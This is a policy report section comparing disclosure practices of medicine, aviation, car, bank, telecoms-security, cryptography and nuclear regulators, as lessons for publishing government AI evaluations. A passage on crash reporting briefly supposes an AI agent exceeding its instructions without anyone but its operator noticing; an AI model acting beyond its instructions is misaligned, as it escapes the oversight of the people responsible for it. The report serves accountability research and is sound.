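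## What do regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars disclose?

US regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars all publish their general rules for testing products, but differ in what they publish about each product. Car regulators are the most open and release crash-test results for named models. Medicines regulators publish their agreements and a good deal of trial data, while the aviation regulator keeps most test data private. All three have legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack, so their practices are better evidence of what a government can safely publish than of what companies would accept voluntarily.

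The table shows the usual disclosure practices of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The medicines column also covers the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

| What can be disclosed | Medicines | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the testing | Most trials on a public register, by law since 2007 | Usually announced by the manufacturer | Models chosen for crash tests announced |
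| Parties | Company named on the trial register | Manufacturer named on the certificate | Manufacturer and model named |
| Terms | FDA's written agreements public since 1974 | General rules public, company procedures mostly not | General rules public, no agreement needed |
| Test methods | Many trial plans public since 2017 | Requirements public, detailed test plans mostly not | Public |
| Results | Summaries public in the US since 2008, fuller reports in the EU since 2016 | Mostly unpublished | Public by model since 1979 |
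| Action taken on results | Approval reviews public, refusal letters since 2025 with interruptions | Certificates and safety orders public | Recalls public |

### The FDA's rule on agreements

Section 20.108 of title 21 of the federal regulations requires the FDA to make its written agreements and memoranda of understanding available to the public (current text in eCFR's *Agreements between the Food and Drug Administration and other departments*). The agency must post on its website each finished agreement with "any entity", a term broad enough to include companies.

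FDA's *Agreements and Memoranda of Understanding Between the Food and Drug Administration* (2012) explains that the agency announced the policy in October 1974, after consumers, companies, professional groups and other agencies had shown widespread interest in the texts of its agreements. The FDA printed the agreements in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until it switched to posting them online in 2012. The only commenter on the switch warned that the agency removes old documents from its website, which makes the site an unreliable historical record. The FDA replied that it would keep the agreements in its archives and that anyone could request them. The Commerce Department's removal of its notice of three AI testing agreements in May 2026 suggests that the warning was reasonable.

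The rule's one explicit exception is for agreements about the FDA's criminal investigations. The FDA does not have to post these, but it must still release them on request, after deleting confidential investigative techniques and any guidelines that would help people evade the law.

The rule also covers only written agreements. The 2012 notice refers to "publicly disclosable" agreements, which suggests that the agency can withhold some material on other grounds. An FDA staff manual lists cooperative research agreements (CRADAs) among the kinds the agency signs, and statute would still protect a partner's trade secrets in a CRADA.

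FDA's public list, *Domestic MOUs*, gives the purpose, partners and dates of each agreement. One entry is a 2020 agreement on using nanotechnology against cancer, whose partners include NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST has therefore already worked under an agreement that its partner had to publish.

The rule is only a partial model for AI. It shows that an agency can publish agreements routinely, without deciding each time whether the public should see one. But we can't tell from it whether companies would refuse to cooperate if the government published the terms of their agreements. The FDA doesn't need a company's agreement to review its medicine, because the company can't sell the medicine without approval, and many of the listed agreements divide work between public bodies.

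### Trial registers and clinical reports

Drug companies run or pay for most of the trials of their own medicines. The FDA reviews the plans before a company tests a new drug on people, inspects some of the trial sites, and analyses the data when the company applies for approval. This arrangement gives companies an incentive to publish only the trials that went well.

Registration makes that harder. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and a 2007 law required most medicine trials beyond the earliest stage to be registered. The sponsor must register the trial and state what it will measure within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must normally post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the main data, though it can delay this for a product the FDA has not yet approved. Outsiders can then see that a trial took place even if its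 results never appear.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues at the University of Oxford checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found in 2020 that sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% overall. The law allowed heavy daily fines, but the government had not imposed any. The researchers could count the missing results only because the trials were on the register. Nobody can do the same for CAISI's evaluations because there is no public list of them.

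Summaries can also mislead, as happened with the flu drug Tamiflu. The British government spent more than £400 million stockpiling it, partly because it believed the drug prevented serious complications. Independent researchers asked for the full trial reports for years before the manufacturer, Roche, released them in 2013. The researchers concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

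The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, discloses more than the American register does. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit with applications made since the start of 2015. These reports often run to thousands of pages and explain the trial's design, what happened to the participants and how the company analysed the data. The policy also covers applications that the agency refused or the company withdrew. Companies propose redactions to protect commercial secrets and patients' identities, and the agency decides whether to accept them.

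The first reports appeared in October 2016. The agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It still published reports on Covid-19 medicines, and it restarted the wider programme in September 2023, at first only for new active substances. It has never carried out a planned second phase, which would have released data on individual patients.

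Drug companies argued in court that whole reports were commercially confidential. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in two cases about requests for documents, holding that a company must explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. Companies still applied for approval of new medicines in the EU, but they had no real alternative if they wanted to sell there.

The comparison with AI holds better for registration than for full reports. A register entry for an AI evaluation could list the model, the type of risk and the start date without disclosing any test questions. Publishing a full AI evaluation report is more dangerous than publishing a clinical trial report, because it might contain a working attack, while a trial report rarely helps anyone do harm.

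### Letters refusing a medicine

When the FDA can't approve a medicine in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades the agency kept the letter confidential unless it later approved the medicine, so the public learned about a refusal mainly from the company. Its regulations also prevented it from confirming that an application existed unless that was already public.

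A 2015 analysis by FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by an advocate of publication. When the agency had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, companies did not mention the request about 40% of the time, according to the FDA.

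Companies disclosed even less about "refuse-to-file" letters, in which the FDA rejects an application as inadequate for a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal in them.

This is direct evidence of what happens when the public must rely on a company to report a government reviewer's findings. Most of what the public knows about CAISI's findings also comes from companies. AI developers may be more candid, since a bad test result does not stop them from selling a model, but outsiders have no letters to check their accounts against.

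On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. All of them concerned medicines it later approved, and most were already in its approval files, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). The FDA went further on 4 September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but keep the companies' names. By August 2026 its database held 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

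One of the letters contradicted a company's account. After the FDA refused its drug relacorilant on 30 December 2025, Corcept Therapeutics said that it was "surprised and disappointed". The letter, published on 28 January, showed that officials had warned the company several times about its trials and told it to expect "significant review issues" if it applied. The drug's main trial had met its goal, as Corcept had announced, but the FDA wrote that the result probably exaggerated the drug's benefit. Corcept's shares fell by as much as 16% after the letter came out, according to Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk*.

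Publication can also start a useful argument. In July 2026 the Swedish company Ascelia Pharma at first announced only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and documents for its liver-imaging drug. Days after the agency posted its letter to the company, Ascelia described the objections in more detail and disputed one of them. The FDA thought earlier results might have biased the new readers of the scans, and Ascelia replied that those readers had never seen the results. But PharmaVoice, which described the exchange, also reports that the FDA redacted its letter to Galderma, the maker of a rival to Botox, so heavily that the company's own announcement contained more information.

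Companies now seem to disclose more on their own. Disc Medicine, for instance, published its refusal letter in February 2026 when it announced the refusal, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. But this is only an impression, because nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 analysis on letters issued since the change.

The FDA has been unreliable in publishing its refusal letters, and the legal basis for publishing them is disputed. The law firm Arnold & Porter objected in *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) that the FDA had long treated every part of an unapproved application as confidential. In April 2026 the agency stopped posting letters after an unnamed drug company petitioned it for a larger role in the process and fuller redaction. It resumed on 10 July with 14 letters, according to Fierce Biotech.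 In October it published a plan, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), that put refusal letters first among its priorities. By 12 November it appeared to have paused again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

Section 20.108, the rule on agreements, is a binding regulation and has lasted since the 1970s, whereas officials began releasing refusal letters under a policy and interrupted the releases within eight months. The FDA had planned to propose a formal rule in October 2026, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. The consumer group CSPI (2026) pointed out that equivalent documents for medical devices, animal drugs and certain tobacco products were still secret in March.

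Redaction used to be another obstacle. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, favoured publishing the letters but later explained that the agency lacked the staff to redact them, according to Life Science Leader. A staff shortage is a weaker excuse now that AI can do some of the work. MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews* reports that the FDA's parent department used AI to process 13,089 pages in about eight hours, with human analysts reviewing every proposed redaction. A seven-page AI framework would take little work to redact, with or without AI.

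The largest difference from AI testing is that an FDA letter keeps a product off the market. A company that dislikes publication can sue or petition, but it still has to satisfy the agency, whereas an AI developer could withdraw its next model from testing. On the other hand, the FDA can protect patients without publishing anything, while an evaluator that can't delay a launch has little except publicity to influence a developer that ignores a serious finding.

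### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify the design of a new type of airliner before its manufacturer can sell it for use in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation and test, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, these people are company employees who examine designs on the FAA's behalf and decide whether particular parts meet the rules. A smaller FAA office supervises them.

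When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to this programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the aircraft, and eventually 79 of 91. The public could read the general rules for delegation, but not the plans or the safety assessments that Boeing produced under them.

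The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it from high-speed flight to low-speed flight and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who set pilots' training did not know about the extension, and in 2016 they agreed that the manuals did not have to describe MCAS.

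A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the first crash.

A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to judge the whole system. In January 2021 Boeing admitted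 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

The FAA also did not publish a key risk estimate. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing a year later, nine months after the second crash.

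These separate failures of disclosure need different remedies. Publishing the delegation agreement would not have revealed MCAS's new powers, because Boeing had not properly explained them to the officials who needed to know. But if the FAA had been required to publish its estimate, airlines or foreign regulators might have grounded the aircraft before the second crash.

Congress mostly addressed the first problem. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and review critical design features before delegating decisions about them. Managers who improperly pressure these employees can face penalties. The Act gives the FAA far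 more information, but most of it is not public.

In 2019 Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, used FOIA to request the documents on which the FAA would base its decision to let the MAX fly again. The FAA withheld much of the technical material as Boeing's confidential commercial information. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023, even though both the FAA and Boeing had publicly promised transparency.

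The comparison with AI works best for what the evaluator gets to see. A developer that changes a model after the government has tested it creates the same gap in the evaluator's knowledge as Boeing's change to MCAS did, and a testing agreement could require the developer to report such changes. State evaluators have one advantage over the FAA because they run many of their own tests instead of delegating them to the developer. But Boeing misled the FAA even though the agency could demand documents and ground aircraft. An evaluator without those powers has even more reason to specify in writing what a company must tell it.

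### Safety reports that aviation keeps confidential

Aviation also provides the best evidence that confidentiality can improve safety. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier and told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

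The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but many pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has since received about two million reports, and anyone can search a public database of the edited versions.

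Congress extended this protection in 1996. The FAA must withhold safety information that a company or person provides voluntarily if the agency finds that the information helps it do its job and that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information. A later law protects several reporting programmes, including airlines' analyses of flight-recorder data, from FOIA requests.

This is a good reason to keep some of what AI developers tell evaluators confidential, particularly near misses and mistakes that outsiders would otherwise never hear about, but it gives little reason to hide the agreement itself. The FAA's regulations require it to describe a proposed reporting programme in the Federal Register, explain why the information needs protection and normally invite public comments before it grants that protection. Anyone can therefore read the terms of the confidentiality.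 The protection also doesn't prevent accident investigators from publishing what caused a crash.

The comparison is also limited because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but removing a company's name from an AI incident report may do little to hide its identity.

### Crash tests

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve models before sale. NHTSA buys some cars and checks whether they comply. If a car fails or has a dangerous defect, the agency can order a recall.

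Since 1979 NHTSA has also published the results of crash tests that go beyond the legal minimum. It chooses popular or newly redesigned models, gets ordinary production cars and has laboratories crash them under a published procedure. In the main frontal test, a car hits a solid barrier at 35 miles per hour while sensors in dummies measure the forces on the head, chest and legs. NHTSA converts the measurements into a rating of one to five stars, which manufacturers have had to display on new cars' window stickers since 2007. It also releases the underlying reports and data.

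Publishing test results can be enough to influence manufacturers. Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by several governments and consumer groups, published its first results in February 1997 and gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting adults. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so within months. Rover stopped making the 100 before the end of the year, although Euro NCAP had no power to ban it.

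Car testing also shows the risks of letting manufacturers know the tests in advance. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, began crashing only the driver's-side corner of a car into a barrier. Some manufacturers then strengthened that side. The institute later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for the same rating. Volkswagen went further and fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring exhaust on the road.

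Regulators can publish a whole crash-test procedure and still learn how strong a car is, because the car can't memorise the test. An AI evaluator has to keep its questions private, as the Volkswagen case suggests, but can still publish results. Another difference, according to AP, is that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Star ratings for cars are useful because every car hits the same barrier at the same speed. Published AI scores would be harder to compare if each model faced different tests.

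The closest AI equivalent is a test of a model with public weights. Like NHTSA, CAISI can get such a model without the developer's help, so it doesn't risk losing access by publishing a bad score.

### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and more advanced driver assistance. It didn't need their consent, because the law lets it demand safety information and fine companies that refuse. The agency gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, then extended this to five days in 2025.

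NHTSA publishes the reports as a table that lists the company, vehicle, date, damage and injuries. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Tesla has asked for this far more broadly than Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, so readers could often find out how a Waymo crash happened but not how a Tesla crash did.

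In the first figures for driver assistance, which NHTSA released in June 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank companies because it did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven, and because some cars transmit crash data automatically while others depend on a driver's complaint. Similarly, an AI developer that monitored its models closely could look worse than a careless rival because it would detect more incidents.

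Compulsory reporting makes dishonesty easier to punish. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and separately paid $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report.

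The August 2026 framework reportedly has no process for telling the public about incidents, so NHTSA's order is a useful model for part of what is missing. The main difficulty in adapting the order is deciding what counts as an incident. Police, insurers and witnesses can see the damage from a crash, but the company running an AI agent may be the only one to notice that the agent exceeded its instructions.

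## What is disclosed where testing involves bank secrets or national security?

Bank examiners, telecoms security testers, cryptography laboratories and nuclear inspectors handle material that could do damage if it leaked, yet the public can still read much of their work. US bank regulators must publish enforceable agreements but keep informal ones secret. For several years Britain published blunt reports on the security of Huawei's equipment without revealing where the flaws were. The Huawei case is the closest to AI testing because it depended on a company's cooperation and the testers looked for weaknesses that a hostile state could use.

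### Public and secret agreements with banks

When examiners find serious problems at a US bank, the regulator can respond formally or informally. A formal agreement is a signed document that the regulator can enforce with fines or a further order. The usual informal document is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), in which the bank's directors promise to fix the problems. The regulator can't fine a bank just for breaking an MOU, but it can then take formal action.

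Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(u), bank regulators must each month publish their final orders and any written agreements they can enforce. They may withhold an agreement if they decide that publishing it would be against the public interest. They may delay publishing a final order, but not withhold it, and only if they find in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety and soundness.

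Congress introduced the rule after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s, at great cost to taxpayers. Until then, regulators had kept most of these actions confidential. A 1989 law required them to publish final orders, and a 1990 law added enforceable agreements. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of final orders and agreements* sets a similar rule for the government-sponsored mortgage companies. FindLaw's *Public disclosure of final orders and agreements* shows that the regulator may withhold an agreement if disclosing it would seriously threaten a company's financial health, but may not withhold anything from Congress.

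In September 2024, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a formal agreement with Wells Fargo about weak controls against money laundering. The agreement listed what the bank had to fix and which new business needed the regulator's approval first, but the examination reports that led to it stayed secret.

The public's access to an agreement therefore depends on whether the regulator can enforce it, however important its contents are. Although the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of agreements* lets regulators enforce "any written agreement" with a bank, in practice they treat MOUs as unenforceable and don't publish them. If Congress copied this disclosure rule for AI, most testing agreements would stay secret, since they are MOUs too.

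### Why examination findings stay secret

Regulators also keep their examination reports and bank ratings confidential. A separate FOIA exemption, Exemption 8, covers these records. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington said the exemption was meant to prevent frank criticism from causing a run on a sound bank and to keep banks cooperating with their examiners. A bank may not publish its own rating or report without permission, whereas AI companies have chosen which government findings to describe.

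Publicizing doubts about a bank can contribute to a run. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer released letters in which he had warned regulators that IndyMac, a large Californian lender, might fail. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and the government closed the bank in July. IndyMac's regulator blamed Schumer, but the Treasury's inspector general later found that the regulator had been slow to deal with the bank's risky lending. The letters probably hastened the failure of a bank that was already in deep trouble.

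The 1989 law provides better evidence about the effects of publishing agreements and orders, because researchers can compare the years before and after it. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that regulators acted sooner and more often once the public could see their orders, though the orders also contained more boilerplate. Banks under published orders lost some of their uninsured deposits, and weak banks failed faster. Whether this is harmful depends on the bank's condition, because early withdrawals protect customers if the bank would have failed anyway but may cause a sound bank to fail.

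This argument for secrecy doesn't apply well to AI. Reporting that a bank is weak can make it weaker, because depositors may withdraw their money, but reporting that a model's safeguards failed one time in five doesn't make the model more dangerous unless the report also explains how to get past them.

### Stress tests

Stress tests are the main exception to secrecy about a bank's condition. The Federal Reserve estimates how much money each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. It publishes each bank's results by name.

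The first published test came in May 2009, during the financial crisis, when a run was a serious possibility. The Fed released estimated losses for 19 large companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. No run followed, and all but one of the ten raised what they needed without more government money. The government had promised in advance to provide capital if private investors would not, which probably did much to keep people calm. In 2010 Congress permanently required that a summary of the results be published.

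European supervisors had a worse experience when they published results for 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven banks failed. The two largest Irish banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. Publication had given a weak test more credibility than it deserved, at least for a while. An AI evaluator that published only that a model had passed would run the same risk.

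The Fed publishes the hypothetical recession it uses in its stress tests, but it long withheld details of the models that estimate banks' losses because it feared they would adjust their investments to suit the models. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed was setting capital requirements by secret rules. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. The dispute is much like the one over AI test questions, except that a bank's results determine how much capital it must hold.

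### What the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve then made a rare exception to its secrecy and published its examiners' letters and ratings, along with a review of its own supervision. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found.

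According to the review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2022 supervisors decided to deal with its poor risk management through a memorandum of understanding rather than a formal agreement. They spent more than seven months drafting the memorandum and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

The run began after the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of investments and needed new capital. Keeping the 31 findings secret neither prevented the run nor caused the collapse. The bank's public accounts already showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on other investments, and few depositors had reacted. Publishing the findings earlier might have led customers to leave in an orderly way, or it might have started the run sooner.

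The bank's failure is better evidence about supervisors than about depositors. Nobody outside could see the supervisors' findings, so nobody could ask why the bank had not fixed the problems or why a memorandum of understanding was taking so long. Congress could have asked in private, but only if it had known there was a problem. The stress tests didn't help either, because the bank had grown so quickly that its first was not due until 2024.

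### The centre that tested Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, became a major supplier to British networks after winning a contract with BT in the mid-2000s. The British government worried that flaws in Huawei's equipment, accidental or deliberate, could let attackers spy on calls or shut networks down. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on arrangements that included a testing centre in Banbury, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC).

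Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). Its staff were Huawei employees, but they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Their main duty was to GCHQ, and later to its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wrote that "a self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to give enough assurance, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit* reported. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff. It also questioned why the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after the BT contract, in a passage that the UK Government (2013) reprinted in its response.

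The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains why the government decided against that. Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated outsiders' access to its code. The government also feared that taxpayers could become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. Instead, it chose to strengthen oversight by having GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and a new board check the centre's work and independence every year.

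The head of the NCSC chaired the board and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year, at the government's expense.

### What the Huawei reports disclosed

In 2015 the HCSEC Oversight Board advised that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, and it repeated this in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In 2018 it reduced its assurance to "limited". Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering.

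The 2019 report gives specific technical findings. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, testers found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions. A later version had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 22% of the direct calls to one family of text-copying functions used unsafe variants, despite Huawei's own coding rules.

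The board listed types of vulnerability, such as default passwords and memory errors, without saying where in the code they occurred, and it did not identify the ten flaws or explain how to reach them. It also left out the name of an outdated operating system that many of the products used, though Reuters had already identified it as VxWorks. These omissions did not weaken the criticism, because readers could judge how careless the engineering was without knowing how to attack the products.

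The board wrote that it published so much to justify its lower level of assurance and to help operators without a seat on the board understand their risks. It also wrote that the published text contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex. The centre's test reports went to the operators and remained private. The board adopted its own report unanimously, so Huawei's representatives approved it.

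Disclosure of serious flaws could wait until they had been fixed. The sixth report, in 2020, mentioned a flaw of "national significance", according to Converge Digest. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) described critical vulnerabilities that testers had found in broadband equipment in 2019. By then Huawei had repaired them all and rewritten some of the code, which the centre had rechecked. The report also recorded that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, although its general engineering had not improved.

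No public evidence links an attack to anything in the reports, but they damaged Huawei's reputation. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), Skadden called the 2019 edition the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government, and thought it strengthened American officials' case against the company. However, the board had concluded that the defects did not result from interference by the Chinese state.

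Huawei nevertheless kept paying for the centre, promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering and agreed to continue the arrangement in 2021. This is the best available evidence against the claim that a company will abandon testing if the government publishes embarrassing results. But leaving would have endangered Huawei's British business, since the NCSC described the centre as a fundamental part of the arrangements for managing the risks of the company's equipment.

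### Where the Huawei arrangement fell short

The government published the board's terms of reference but does not appear to have published the 2010 arrangements. The terms mention a letter from Huawei's headquarters guaranteeing the centre's independence, but the published reports omit the annex containing it. Without these documents, outsiders couldn't check exactly what Huawei had promised.

In 2020, the board disclosed that "a contractual matter" had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. It insisted that no contract should do this, but did not describe the clause or the products. Without the missing text, readers could not tell how the arrangement had restricted the testing.

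Nothing required the government to publish the reports. The terms of reference left distribution to the National Security Adviser and made most information that board members received confidential. Every page of the 2019 report carries a notice that its contents are exempt from freedom of information law. Officials published it anyway, which shows that such a notice doesn't mean publication would be harmful.

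Publication then stopped, though the centre kept working. After nearly two years without a new report, City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then a minister, had shelved the next one. By then the government had ordered operators to remove Huawei's technology from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), so the reports may have seemed less important. But operators could keep using the equipment for several years, and the public lost its only regular account of how safe it was.

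### Cryptographic products

Since 1995, NIST and the Canadian government have run a programme to test cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data or manage secret keys. Accredited private laboratories test each module, usually at the manufacturer's expense, and officials review the results before issuing a certificate, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive unclassified data.

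The requirements are public. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* explains that the main one is a standard called FIPS 140. Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, so publishing the requirements does little harm. Manufacturers are meant to design their products to pass.

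Anyone can search the certificates by company and product. The NIST list had 771 active entries in late November 2026, the newest for a Google module that encrypts and compresses data. NIST also lists revoked and out-of-date certificates, and publishes a document for each module describing what it does and how to use it securely. The laboratory's full report, the source code and confidential design documents stay private. Most failures also stay private, because only modules that pass get a certificate.

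NIST warns that it has not verified the manufacturers' descriptions of their modules and that a listing is not an endorsement. The warning is sensible because validated products have had serious flaws. In 2019 the American company Yubico replaced validated security keys after finding that they generated numbers that were not random enough just after being switched on.

Publishing the certificates has caused no known harm, and publishing the standards has exposed at least one serious weakness. In 2006 NIST approved a method, promoted by the NSA, for generating random numbers. A year later two Microsoft researchers, working from the public text, showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST didn't withdraw the method until 2014, after leaked NSA documents had strengthened suspicions that such a secret existed. If the method had not been public,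 outside researchers would have been much less likely to find the problem.

AI evaluators could copy the searchable list more easily than the public tests, because AI models, unlike modules, have no agreed standard to pass or fail and can memorise published questions.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and keeps its own inspectors at each one. Its rules make licensing documents and correspondence public unless an exception applies. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must explain in a sworn statement why the information is confidential. A separate law protects "safeguards information", such as details of guards, alarms and plans for resisting an attack, even when it is not classified.

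The NRC publishes voluntary commitments as well as licences. In January 2012 a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator at the San Onofre plant in California. In a public letter that March, the NRC recorded the owner's promise not to restart either reactor until the owner understood the damage and the NRC agreed. A year later the NRC released the manufacturer's analysis of the failure, with commercial secrets removed. The owner closed the plant permanently in 2013, blaming uncertainty about when it could restart.

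Security inspections are much less open. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took its whole website offline and restored it in stages. In 2004 it stopped publishing security findings, but it relaxed that policy two years later. It now normally releases a cover letter showing whether inspectors found a significant problem, without describing the problem. It also stages mock attacks on plants and sends Congress both a public summary and a restricted version of the results. No sabotage of an American plant is publicly known to have resulted from these disclosures.

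Excessive secrecy once delayed public disclosure of a leak at a nuclear fuel plant. In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began withholding almost all documents about the Tennessee plant where Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there. Nobody was hurt, but the solution could have started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction if it had collected in a deep enough pool. The public didn't find out until more than a year later, when the NRC described the leak in a report to Congress.

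The NRC had good reason to hide details of naval fuel, but it had also used that reason to withhold an order recording ordinary safety changes that the company had agreed to make. Local people couldn't use their right to request a hearing on the order because they didn't know the order existed. After members of Congress complained, the NRC changed its policy and released many of the documents.

### The closest case to AI testing

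The table compares the conditions that affect what a tester can safely publish.

| | Banks | Huawei | Cryptography | Nuclear plants | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies take part | Legal duty | To keep selling in Britain | To sell to federal agencies | Legal duty | Mostly voluntary |
| Who tests | Government examiners | Company staff directed by GCHQ | Private laboratories | Operators and government inspectors | Government evaluators |
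| Main danger of publishing findings | A run on the bank | Attacks on networks | Attacks, if flaws are unrepaired | Sabotage | Attacks or help with weapons |
| Can the government stop use? | Yes | Yes, by law since 2021 | Only in federal agencies | Yes | Usually no specific power |

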